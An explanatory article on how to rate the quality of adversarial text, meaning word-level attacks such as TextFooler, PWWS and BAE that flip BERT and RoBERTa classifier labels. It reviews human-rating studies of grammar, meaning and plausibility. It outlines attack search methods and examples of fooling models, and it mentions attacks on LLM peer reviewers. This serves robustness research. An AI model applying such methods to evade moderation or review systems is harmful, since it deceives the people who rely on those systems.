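# Rating the quality of adversarial text, by its authors and by independent raters

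## What adversarial text is and why fooling the model is not enough

Adversarial text is text written or altered to make a language-processing model get it wrong. Most of these models classify text, such as by marking an e-mail as spam, a comment as abuse, or a review as favourable or unfavourable. Spammers have written messages to evade such filters since the early 2000s. Researchers now do the same, by hand or with programs, to find a model's weak points before an attacker does. Each such text is called an adversarial example, and the model it is meant to fool is the target model.

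A researcher can quickly check whether an example fools the model by submitting the text and reading the output, but people have to judge whether the example is grammatical and whether a person would ever write it. To evaluate an attack method, someone also has to report how much effort the example took.

### One altered film review

*Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) includes an example from a review that calls the film *City by the Sea* "a waste of de niro, mcdormand and the other good actors". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled the review negative with 98% confidence. An attack program called PSO then changed "waste" to "moor", and BERT labelled the result positive with 93% confidence.

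PSO is a word-level attack, which replaces or inserts single words. Other attacks change characters, but those tend to leave misspellings that a reader or a spell-checker notices. TextFooler, another word-level attack, uses a typical search method. It deletes each word of the review in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the model's confidence. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries substitutes of similar meaning until the model's label changes.

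A query is one submission of a candidate text to the target model. Ranking the words of a twenty-word review this way takes twenty queries before the program tries any substitutes. The total varies widely by search method. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) counted 77 queries for TextFooler's search on film reviews and 3,226 for a genetic algorithm, which breeds many altered versions of the text at once.

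The standard score for an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempted texts that the target model gets wrong after the attack. Only texts the model originally got right count as attempts. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those, the rate is 50%.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* explains the usual terms. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to send queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters (the numbers set during training). TextFooler is a black-box attack because it needs only the model's outputs.

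### What the success rate leaves out

The "moor" review counts as a full success, although no reviewer would write it. Two other examples in the same table are worse. One comes from BAE, an attack that hides a word and replaces it with BERT's guess. BAE changed "a bad sign" to "a good sign", and the model's label went from negative to positive. The rest of the sentence still criticizes the film, so readers may disagree about whether the new version is negative or positive. If it is positive, the model labeled it correctly and was not fooled.

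PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, changed the opening of a review from "A refreshing Korean film" to "axerophthol review Korean film". Axerophthol is vitamin A, and WordNet lists it as a synonym of "A". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that attacks using WordNet ignore which sense of a word is meant, and that a large share of the substitutes from four widely used methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

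Morris and colleagues tested how much of a success rate consists of such cases by rebuilding TextFooler with stricter rules. They ran a grammar checker on every candidate and raised the minimum similarity required between a word and its substitute, and between the old sentence and the new one, choosing the thresholds from human judgments. On film reviews, the success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. On the other four datasets, it fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. When asked whether the changes kept the meaning of a film review, people gave the surviving examples an average of 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for the examples from the original TextFooler.

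Thresholds this strict also reject some alterations that a reader would accept, so 10.6% is not the true share of good examples. But the drop from 86.6% is large enough to make BERT look fairly robust to synonyms rather than highly vulnerable to them.

The same experiment corrected a false ranking of attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the older genetic attack, but when Morris and colleagues held both to the same rules, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often at both the strict and loose settings. TextFooler's apparent lead came from accepting worse substitutes. The main problem with reporting success rates alone is that an attack can raise its rate this way, and readers can't tell from the number.

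In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people a mix of unaltered reviews and reviews that had fooled the model after being altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Readers gave the correct original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. People misread some unaltered reviews too, so the attacks account for roughly 17 points of the loss. Results varied widely between attacks. For BAE and one other attack, readers agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time, close to chance, while for four of the nine attacks, agreement did not differ significantly from that for unaltered reviews.

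Label preservation means that human readers still give the altered text the label that was correct for the original. If they don't, the model makes no error by changing its prediction. Label preservation is only one of several relevant properties. Morris and colleagues show a review in which "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical and still favourable, but very odd. Oddness matters if the text has to get past a human moderator or persuade a reader, as fake news does. It hardly matters in some other settings. For example, people who download a pirated document know that somebody has tampered with it and don't mind, as long as they can read it.

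### How AdvGLUE filtered automatic attacks

The best-known attempt to clean up automatic attacks with human help is AdvGLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues described in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). GLUE is an older collection of language-understanding tasks, and AdvGLUE is an adversarial version of five of them, one being the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The team aimed its automatic attacks at three targets: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Then it filtered the results in four steps. For word-level attacks on the film-review task, out of every 100 examples that had fooled their first target, the steps removed these numbers:

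| Step | An example stays if | Removed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | it also fools the other two models | 61.5 |
| Fidelity | the attack changed no more than 15% of the words | 16.0 |
| Agreement | at least four of five annotators give it the same label | 8.1 |
| Label | that label is the original one | 3.9 |

About 10 of the 100 survived. The team expressed this as a filter rate, which is one minus the ratio of the success rate after filtering to the success rate before. For example, TextFooler's success rate on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 9.0%, a filter rate of about 91%. Averaged over word-level and sentence-level attacks, filter rates ranged from 86% to 96% across the five tasks.

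You and Lowd cite the AdvGLUE benchmark for a much-repeated figure, that 90% of automated attacks changed the meaning of the original or confused human annotators. The abstract of the AdvGLUE paper has nearly the same wording, so the error did not start with them, but the appendix does not support the claim. Most of the 90% never reached an annotator. The transfer step removes any example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa, even if it is perfectly good English.

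Of the 100 film-review examples, people saw about 22 and rejected 12, a little over half. On the other four tasks, they rejected between 58% and 71% of what they saw. How many of the remaining examples they would have rejected is unknown. They would probably have rejected examples with many changed words more often. On the other hand, three models may all switch to a new label because that label is correct, so the transfer step may have selected a disproportionate share of bad examples for people to see.

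Even the lower figure reflects badly on the attacks, because the annotators were competent. They came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform that pays people per task, and had to get 85% of a practice batch right before they could start. They averaged 89.2% accuracy on unaltered film-review sentences. If five such people made their mistakes independently, about 9% of unaltered sentences would fail the same two human steps, compared with more than half of the adversarial ones. The annotators also agreed with each other less on adversarial text. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 for unaltered film-review sentences and averaged 0.26 for the output of the attacks.

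Still, the annotators only labeled the text. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept examples with typos and broken grammar, provided that people agreed on the label. One sentence in the finished benchmark describes an idea as "far smaller funny than the original", where the reviewer had written "less funny". The change broke the grammar but preserved the label. That is acceptable in a benchmark for testing models, but anyone who wants to know whether an attack produces good text has to ask about more than the label.

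### Four ways of making an example and four things to rate

You and Lowd proposed a fuller set of questions as part of a system for making adversarial examples. They reasoned that people have good intuitions about language but poor ones about neural networks, while attack programs handle neural networks well and language poorly. So they built an interface that lets people and programs work together, and used it to compare four ways of working.

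In the Auto method, the participant only reads and rates text produced by an attack program (BAE, PWWS or TextFooler). In Manual, the participant rewrites the text unaided and learns after each attempt whether the target model's label has flipped. In Select, the participant sees up to five words chosen by the attack program, each with a drop-down list of substitutes. The participant picks a substitute or types in another word, and immediately sees the model's new label and confidence.

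With saliency, the participant can edit anything and sees each word coloured by its weight in the model's output. The colours update as the text changes. In the simplest version, a word's weight is the model's confidence in the correct label with the word present, minus its confidence with the word deleted. If deleting "waste" lowers confidence from 0.98 to 0.60, "waste" scores 0.38 and gets a strong colour.

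You and Lowd use "gray-box" in an unusual sense to describe Select and Saliency. Their participants see intermediate results from the attack program, which only queries the model, and learn nothing about the model's architecture.

One of the paper's examples shows the purpose of having a person work with the algorithm. A review praises a road-trip film with "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". PWWS alone replaced "Blue" with "disconsolate", which flipped the label but made the phrase nonsensical. A person working from the same spot wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which also flipped the label and reads like something a reviewer might say. This is one hand-picked case, and the paper's pilot results come from the authors testing the system and scoring their own examples.

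The target model was RoBERTa, a retrained BERT from 2019. Models of that generation are now outdated, and success rates against them are weak evidence about the large language models that have since taken over most of this work. Quality ratings are still needed, though. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) makes character-, word- and sentence-level changes to scientific papers to mislead language models that write peer reviews, and reports a study with 31 graduate students that examined, among other things, how well the changes stay hidden. *Q-FAKER* (2025) has four people score meaning and naturalness from 1 to 5. Some attack research also still uses the older models, such as *LBA* (2026), which includes BERT among its targets.

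You and Lowd's participants rate four dimensions on a Likert scale, a short ordered scale that here runs from 1 to 5. Grammar combines two questions in one score: whether the text is free of syntax errors and whether it keeps the original meaning or something close to it. "A good sign", for example, would be free of syntax errors but would not keep the meaning. Plausibility measures whether the text reads as something a native speaker would naturally have written, and the interface splits it into naturalness, correctness, appropriateness and meaningfulness. Effort is how difficult the participant found it to carry out a successful attack with the given method. Helpfulness is how much the information on the screen, such as the word lists or the colours, helped the participant.

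| Dimension | What it describes | What a 5 means | Who is able to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | the text | best quality | the maker, or any competent reader; whether the meaning survived requires seeing the original |
| Plausibility | the text | best quality | the maker, or any competent reader |
| Effort | the making of the text | most difficult | only the maker, though software can log time and queries |
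| Helpfulness | the tool | most helpful | only someone who has used the tool |

The last column shows how far each rating can be checked. Other people can also rate grammar and plausibility, and You and Lowd planned to have this done by crowd workers who had made none of the examples. Effort and helpfulness are rated only by the person who made the example, so there is no second rating to compare. As the third column shows, a 5 is desirable on three of the dimensions but undesirable on effort, so an average over all four has no meaning.

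## Rating grammar separately from meaning

You and Lowd's grammar score covers both syntax and meaning, so the BAE example with "a good sign" is hard to rate. A rater who takes grammar in the ordinary sense gives it a 5, one who thinks mainly of meaning gives it a 1, and one who weighs both might give it a 3.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the opposite fault with an altered line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" The verb is wrong but the meaning is intact, so it could also get a 3. Someone who saw only the two scores couldn't tell that one example has a grammar problem and the other a meaning problem. Disagreement between raters is just as hard to interpret, because they may disagree about the text or about which half of the question matters more.

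This ambiguity affects the main comparison in You and Lowd's pilot, where examples made with human help scored higher on grammar than fully automatic ones. The people may have repaired broken syntax, or they may have avoided words that reversed the meaning. The difference matters because a grammar checker could do some of the syntax repair without them.

You and Lowd combined the questions because they count an attack as failed if the text becomes unreadable or its emotion flips. The rule is sensible, but applying it doesn't require a combined score. If raters give "a good sign" a 5 for grammar and a 1 for meaning, the researcher can reject it for the 1 and know that the problem was its meaning.

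Label preservation also needs its own question, because a text's correct label can change even when its meaning doesn't. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but can change its correct label. In practice, it is more common for the meaning to change while the label stays the same, as when a restaurant review loses a detail about the soup but is still unfavourable.

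Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, show how far the ratings can diverge. Their attack, PLAT, replaces whole phrases and uses language models trained on each class of text to reject replacements that would suit the wrong label. They compared it with CLARE, a word-level attack, on 100 successful attacks on Yelp reviews from each program, with six people judging each example:

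| Judgment | PLAT | CLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original meaning | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| Keeps the original sentiment | 77.1% | 49.8% |
| More fluent and grammatical of the pair | 33.1% | 34.6% |

CLARE and PLAT were nearly tied on fluency and grammar, but 27 points apart on the label. In one CLARE example, "The quality of the food has really plummeted" became "has really soared", which is just as grammatical but reverses the meaning. A grammar checker found 0.08 new errors per Yelp review for CLARE and 0.33 for PLAT. Ranking the attacks by grammar alone would therefore have put CLARE first, which is the wrong order for most purposes.

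### Wording the questions

Researchers who want all of this information can ask four short questions. The question about meaning uses wording from Morris and colleagues, and the wording of the question about introduced errors follows their proposal. The other two questions restate the definitions in plain language.

| Property | What the rater sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Label preservation | the altered text alone | Is this review favourable or unfavourable? (with a "cannot tell" option) |
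| Grammar: errors present | the altered text alone | This text follows the rules of English grammar, whether or not it makes sense. (1 to 5, disagree to agree) |
| Grammar: errors introduced | both texts, with the original marked | Did the changes introduce any grammatical errors? (yes or no) |
| Meaning | both texts | The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning. (1 to 5, disagree to agree) |

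Asking about the errors present in a text can give very different results from asking about the errors an attack introduced, because ordinary writing contains mistakes. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues detected about 10.8 errors per review before any attack. Under the first question, the reviewer's mistakes count against the attacker, so the second is better for comparing attack programs. The number of errors present matters when the finished text has to meet a standard, as when a plagiarist disguises a paper that must still read as correct academic English.

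An attack can even lower the error count. Lei and colleagues tested one program that rewrites the entire text in another style, such as that of tweets or the Bible. Its output averaged 0.64 fewer detected errors than the original Yelp reviews, although it shared almost no wording with them. A low error count therefore doesn't show that an attack preserved the original text.

Raters should answer the questions that concern only the altered text before they see the original. Once they know that "engulfed" replaced "plummeted", they can work out what the reviewer meant and may label the altered text based on the original. To judge whether the meaning changed, they need to see both. Morris and colleagues placed the two passages side by side in random order and highlighted the differing characters. Highlighting helps people find a one-word change in a long review, but it also makes them read differently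 from an ordinary reader, so it would spoil a judgment of whether the text seems natural.

Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies got inflated results by asking raters whether two texts were "similar" rather than whether they had the "same meaning". Amazon Mechanical Turk has a ready-made form on which people rate two sentences from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Raters could reasonably call two reviews similar if they differ in only one word out of twenty, even if that word is "good" in one and "bad" in the other. Morris and colleagues give no figures comparing the two wordings on the same texts, so the size of the effect is unknown, but their reasoning is convincing.

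Software that measures similarity has the same weakness. Many attacks use a sentence encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that a formula can score how alike two sentences are, with 1 as the maximum. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee replaced words in news items with either synonyms or antonyms and found that the similarity scores fell at nearly the same rate. Even when the replacements were random common words, the scores stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often set their minimum score at about 0.85 or lower, so passing that check cannot replace asking raters whether the meaning was preserved.

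### Four constraints and two attacks

Morris and colleagues wanted a definition of success that would make attacks comparable. They proposed that an adversarial example has to fool the model and also satisfy a set of constraints, which the researcher chooses to suit the situation. They illustrated each constraint by breaking it in the same line from Shakespeare:

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
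|---|---|---|
| Semantics | the meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | the text is no less grammatical than before | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | few characters or words change | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" |
| Non-suspicion | the text appears unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Software can measure overlap exactly, so they used human raters or a grammar checker only for the other three. They tested TextFooler against BERT, and the older genetic attack against an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time. Both attacks were tested on IMDB film reviews, and TextFooler also on Yelp reviews and single sentences from film reviews.

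To rate meaning, they took 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten answers per example. They proposed an average of 4 ("Agree") as the minimum for calling the meaning preserved, though this threshold is a convention. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, so neither came close to the threshold, although both were supposed to preserve meaning.

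On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer, so a mean near 3 may reflect disagreement among the judges rather than shared uncertainty. It is also hard to tell from an attack's average how many of its individual examples reach 4, which someone building a clean dataset needs to know.

Morris and colleagues didn't ask people about grammar. They preferred software because grammar follows rules, and ran every pair of texts through LanguageTool, an open-source checker with thousands of hand-written rules for English. Their paper contains several error percentages that are easy to confuse:

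| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 50% | TextFooler's altered texts with more detected errors than their originals |
| 32% | the genetic attack's altered texts with more detected errors than their originals |
| 38% | the share of alterations that introduce errors, as given in the abstract |
| 39% | the increase in the total number of errors from the originals to the altered texts |
| 20.1% to 61.2% | TextFooler's error rate on each of five datasets, before any stricter rules |

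The 39% counts errors rather than texts, so one badly damaged review can contribute several. Morris and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 38%, but the five dataset figures for TextFooler average 37.8%, which may be its source. The 38% is the most widely repeated figure. *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, a documentation page for the TextAttack library of attack programs, repeats it from the abstract. The 50% or 32%, or the figure for the matching dataset, is a better basis for comparing a new attack with these results.

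The type of error is as informative as the number. Across 3,115 altered texts, cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294. Wrong verb forms after words like "can't", as in "i can't compares", rose from 25 to 328. Native speakers rarely make these mistakes, so readers may notice them as signs of alteration sooner than they would a missing comma, but a simple count gives both kinds of error equal weight.

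For non-suspicion, people saw a shuffled mix of original and altered film-review sentences and answered whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The breakdown is more useful than the total:

| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 judgments of original sentences | 814 | 186 |
| 1,000 judgments of altered sentences | 430 | 570 |

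In 43% of the judgments, raters took an altered sentence for a real one, and in 19% they took an unaltered sentence for an altered one. The first figure matters most to an attacker who needs to get past a moderator, but overall accuracy doesn't show it. The raters had also been warned that some sentences were altered, which probably made them more suspicious than an ordinary reader.

### What the stricter rules cost

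Morris and colleagues call their stricter version of TextFooler TFAdjusted. To set its threshold for single words, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they chose a minimum similarity of 0.9, compared with TextFooler's 0.5. They then generated sentences at five levels of sentence similarity, had people rate how well 100 examples at each level preserved the original meaning, and chose a minimum of 0.98. TextAttack's documentation still recommends setting thresholds from human judgments in this way.

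The average meaning rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp, still just under the threshold. People's accuracy at spotting altered film-review sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%.

The success rate had dropped by 71 to 88 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Morris and colleagues then removed one rule at a time to see which had caused most of the drop. The table gives the attack success rate in percent. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

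| Dataset | All rules | No grammar check | No sentence-similarity rule | No word-similarity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 5.3 | 5.8 | 22.9 | 74.6 |
| IMDB | 13.9 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 87.1 |
| Film-review sentences | 10.6 | 11.6 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| SNLI | 7.2 | 9.0 | 31.2 | 69.8 |
| MNLI | 14.3 | 15.4 | 44.4 | 82.7 |

Dropping the grammar check raised the attack's success rate by at most 1.8 points. Dropping the sentence-similarity rule raised it by 18 to 31 points, and dropping the word-similarity rule by 42 to 73. These attacks are hard because they must preserve meaning. So if a combined "grammar" score falls under stricter rules or rises with human help, most of the change could come from meaning rather than grammar.

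Removing one rule measures only what that rule adds to the others, so the experiment does not show that an attack can easily produce grammatical text. The similarity rules may already have excluded most of the ungrammatical candidates. Without those rules, the grammar check would have had far more to reject, since LanguageTool found errors in 61.2% of TextFooler's Yelp examples. A checker that missed fewer errors might also have reduced the attack's success more.

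Higher-quality adversarial examples might also make better training data. Morris and colleagues added the output of each attack to BERT's training data and measured its accuracy on ordinary film-review sentences. Accuracy fell slightly with TextFooler's examples and rose slightly with TFAdjusted's. But there were 7,382 examples from TextFooler and only 825 from TFAdjusted, so the sets differed in size as well as quality. Neither set made BERT significantly more resistant to attack.

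### What grammar checkers miss and wrongly flag

Morris and colleagues report a grammatical error rate of 0% for TFAdjusted's examples. The attack discarded any candidate in which LanguageTool found a new error, so this result confirms only that the filter worked as programmed. Determining whether the sentences are grammatical would require a different judge.

Chiang and Lee tested the filter by taking 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changing the verbs to forms that are always wrong in context. On average, they altered 4.37 verbs per item, and LanguageTool detected 0.97 errors per item. It catches some wrong verbs, such as "they does", but evidently misses most.

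TFAdjusted's rules happen to favour errors that the grammar checker misses. Its word-similarity measure often rates another form of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", as closer than a true synonym. Raising the similarity threshold therefore removes synonyms and keeps changed endings, many of which are ungrammatical and get past the checker. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted's output often consists of such changes. Morris and colleagues' own showcase example is mild. Changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" switched BERT's label from negative to positive. The new sentence is still grammatical, but it is odd when written about one film.

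Checkers also flag things that are not grammatical errors. The film-review sentences in this research are in lower case with spaces around the punctuation, which Morris and colleagues note makes them difficult for LanguageTool to parse. Comparing the counts before and after an attack removes flags that apply equally to both versions, but not those raised when the new word triggers an irrelevant rule. *Profiling German Text Simplification with Interpretable Model-Fingerprints* (2026) lists LanguageTool categories for typing errors, capitalization and the consistent spelling of brand names, as well as suggestions about tone and redundancy. A researcher who wants to count grammatical errors has to select the relevant rules and report which ones were on.

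*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the before-and-after method on 3,665 edited sentences, accepting an edit if LanguageTool's error count did not rise. This accepted 94.8% of the good edits, but only 44.2% of the accepted edits were good. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model from Google, accepted 90.6% of the good edits, and 79.5% of the edits it accepted were good. ModernBERT, a newer variant of BERT that the researchers trained for the task, accepted fewer of the good edits (79.6%), but 88.0% of the edits it accepted were good.

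The gap between LanguageTool and the other two is large, but the comparison is not quite fair. The team counted awkward or unclear edits as bad, and a grammar checker is not built to detect those. Gemini also supplied some of the labels, which favours Gemini. The published score for accepting every edit implies a larger share of good edits than the other rows do, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, an unchanged error count is weak evidence that an edit did no harm.

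Language models can also miss language errors. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked more than 50 models whether single sentences contained grammar or spelling errors, using 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences in each of 30 languages. The best model scored 0.36 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models more often accepted a faulty sentence than rejected a correct one.

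That result doesn't measure how well models check ordinary text, because linguists wrote the sentences to be difficult and kept only those that fooled at least two of five test models. The errors also involve fine points, such as the subjunctive in English, rather than the crude faults that attack programs produce. Gemini's better result on edited sentences is probably closer to what a researcher would see with TextFooler's output.

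However, the way Burkert and colleagues selected their sentences does resemble an attack like TFAdjusted. Both searches try many sentences and keep those that a checker misjudges or finds no fault with. An attack that uses a language model as its grammar filter would therefore probably keep errors that the model misses, as TFAdjusted kept errors that LanguageTool missed. The tool that filters the examples should not also grade them. People who have not seen the checker's verdict can answer the two grammar questions above for a random sample of the surviving texts, to estimate how many errors the filter let through.

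## Rating plausibility

A text can be grammatical and still be something nobody would write. *TextFlint* (2021), which describes a toolkit for altering test texts automatically, gives the example "There is an imponderable on the desk", made from a sentence about an apple. A rater who considers only grammar has to give this sentence full marks.

You and Lowd took their definition of plausibility from *TextFlint*. *TextFlint* had three native speakers rate each text for plausibility and for grammar. In one comparison, task-specific changes lowered the plausibility rating from 4.14 to 3.54 but did not change the grammar rating, so grammar ratings alone would not have shown the loss of quality.

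### The four parts of plausibility

In the beer example from You and Lowd, the original phrase was "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer". A rater might judge the program's version and the person's version on the four parts of plausibility like this:

| Part | In plain words | "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer" | "Pabst cheap beer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Would a native speaker put it this way? | No | Nearly, though "cheap Pabst beer" is the usual order |
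| Correctness | Does it make logical sense? | No, a ribbon can't be disconsolate | Yes |
| Appropriateness | Do the words suit the setting? | No, "disconsolate" is a literary word for grief | Yes |
| Meaningfulness | Can a reader tell what the writer means? | Partly, since the friends clearly have plenty of beer | Yes |

One bad word lowers the first version's scores on three of the four parts, so averaging the four would count the same fault three times. Raters also need an explanation of the labels. For example, "correctness" here means logic, but raters could take it to mean grammar.

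Meaningfulness, which You and Lowd describe as "preserving meaningful messages", is the hardest part to define. A rater could take that phrase as an instruction to compare the text with the original. "Pabst cheap beer" loses most of the brand name and adds a remark about the price, so it would be rated lower in a comparison than when read alone. Raters already make that comparison in a separate question about whether the meaning survived. They should therefore judge plausibility from the altered text alone, and meaningfulness should cover only whether that text makes its point clearly.

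### Ways to ask

Researchers have used several tasks to find out whether altered text seems genuine, and the tasks measure different things:

| Task | What it measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how natural the text is, from 1 to 5 | How far the text departs from what a reader expects | Raters' personal standards, and originals that already sound odd |
| Guess whether a person wrote the text or a computer altered it | Suspicion | How readily raters answer "altered" |
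| Mark the altered words | Whether readers can locate the changes | The share of words altered, since random marking finds some of them |
| Compare the text with its original | How much seems to have changed | Visible differences that no ordinary reader would know about |

The naturalness rating is the closest to ordinary reading because the question need not mention computers. The guess puts raters on alert, so it suits settings where moderators watch for fakes.

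Raters guessing whether a text was altered also need to see unaltered texts. A rater who always answers "altered" catches every altered text, so the share caught is of little use without the share of unaltered texts wrongly called altered. Genuine writing can also look suspicious. When Morris and colleagues ran this test, five of ten raters thought a computer had altered a reviewer's genuine sentence, which begins "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue". Five also suspected the version that TextFooler had altered. Without the original's score, a researcher would have attributed the suspicion to the attack instead of the reviewer's style.

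You and Lowd plan a variation in which crowd workers rate each example and identify its source. If workers can't tell a program's output from a person's work, the person's help has probably not made the text much more convincing.

### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi and colleagues combined the guess, the word marking and the comparison in one online questionnaire. The altered texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words that had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

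In the first part, each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order and never saw two versions of the same one. For each text, they judged its sentiment, said whether it was grammatical, rated its clarity from 1 to 4, and guessed whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who answered "altered" then marked the suspect words. In the second part, participants read four new altered texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and marked exactly that many. They saw the originals only in the third part, next to the same four texts, and answered questions about introduced errors and preserved meaning. This order keeps hints in the later parts from influencing earlier answers.

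Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. With equal numbers of each, that amounts to guessing correctly about 69.5% of the time, almost exactly the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found with one attack and different raters. The results for each attack are more informative:

| Text | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected it | Clarity (1 to 4) | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
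|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
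| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | n/a |

BAE and CLARE raised less suspicion than most of the other attacks but were the worst at preserving the label. Both use a language model to propose words that fit the sentence, so they can replace "bad" with "good". TextFooler and Kuleshov, which look for words of similar meaning, usually preserved the label, but their output sounded stranger. Ranking attacks by plausibility alone would favour those that often change the correct label, in which case the model's new prediction is not an error.

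FGA, a faster version of the older genetic attack, did well on both counts. But FGA and IGA, another genetic attack, change at most 20% of the words, while the study allowed the other seven attacks to change up to 40%. Suspicion rose with the share of words changed, so this limit probably explains part of FGA's lead.

The study's texts were also more heavily altered than a typical sample would be, because Dyrmishi and colleagues chose them to cover the range from light to heavy alteration. According to their published counts, 27% of the ratings in the first part were for texts with 35% to 40% of the words changed, and only 22% were for texts within AdvGLUE's 15% limit. The 60.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often readers would suspect an attack's ordinary output.

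Participants found 45.3% of the altered words in the texts they suspected, and 52.4% when they knew how many to look for. Dyrmishi and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are easy to notice, but marking words at random would also find some. About a quarter of the words in the texts in the second part were altered, so a person who marked that many words at random would find about 25% of the altered ones on average. The participants did roughly twice as well.

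Participants suspected altered texts more often when they found them less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", 75.7% of those they rated "barely clear", 56.7% of those they rated "almost clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The last figure is only slightly above the rate for unaltered text. But the same person answered both questions about a text, one right after the other, and may have used the first answer to decide the second. Having different people rate clarity and suspicion would remove that influence.

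### A probable mix-up over grammar

Participants in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues judged whether altered texts were human-written and whether each text respected grammar rules. They suspected 73.0% of the texts for which they answered "no" to the grammar question and 44.6% of those for which they answered "yes". On the plain reading of the question, "yes" means that a text has no errors, so ungrammatical texts aroused much more suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues report the opposite, that people found grammar errors more often in texts they believed were human-written, and conclude that grammar errors do not explain suspicion.

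If the column for texts with errors actually counts the texts that participants considered grammatical, the same mix-up would explain two other odd results. CLARE has the highest published share of texts containing errors (53.8%) but the lowest share with errors introduced by the attack (16.4%), while BERTAttack has the lowest share containing errors (23.7%) and the highest share with introduced errors (55.4%). Participants also appeared to find fewer errors as the number of altered words rose, although LanguageTool found more.

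The two parts of the questionnaire used different texts, which could explain some of the mismatch between present and introduced errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues published the individual answers, which would settle this. Until someone checks them, the study is not good evidence that grammar has no effect on plausibility.

### Who should judge

Of the 378 participants, 136 described themselves as native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 as having professional proficiency and 59 as having limited working proficiency. The three groups gave altered reviews their original label about equally often (71% to 73%). But when they saw both versions, native speakers reported introduced errors in 45.0% of the texts, compared with 40.1% for the professional group and 31.7% for the limited group.

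The professional group suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for the limited group. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe this as higher accuracy, but they don't report how often each group suspected unaltered text. Professional speakers may be better at spotting alterations, or they may distrust more of what they read.

You and Lowd planned to use only native speakers. That suits their definition, which refers to what a native speaker would write, and helps with noticing grammar errors. Being a native speaker matters less for judging the label. Using only native speakers could also give the wrong answer about a text aimed at an international readership, since many of those readers will miss errors that native speakers notice.

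### Degrees of suspicion

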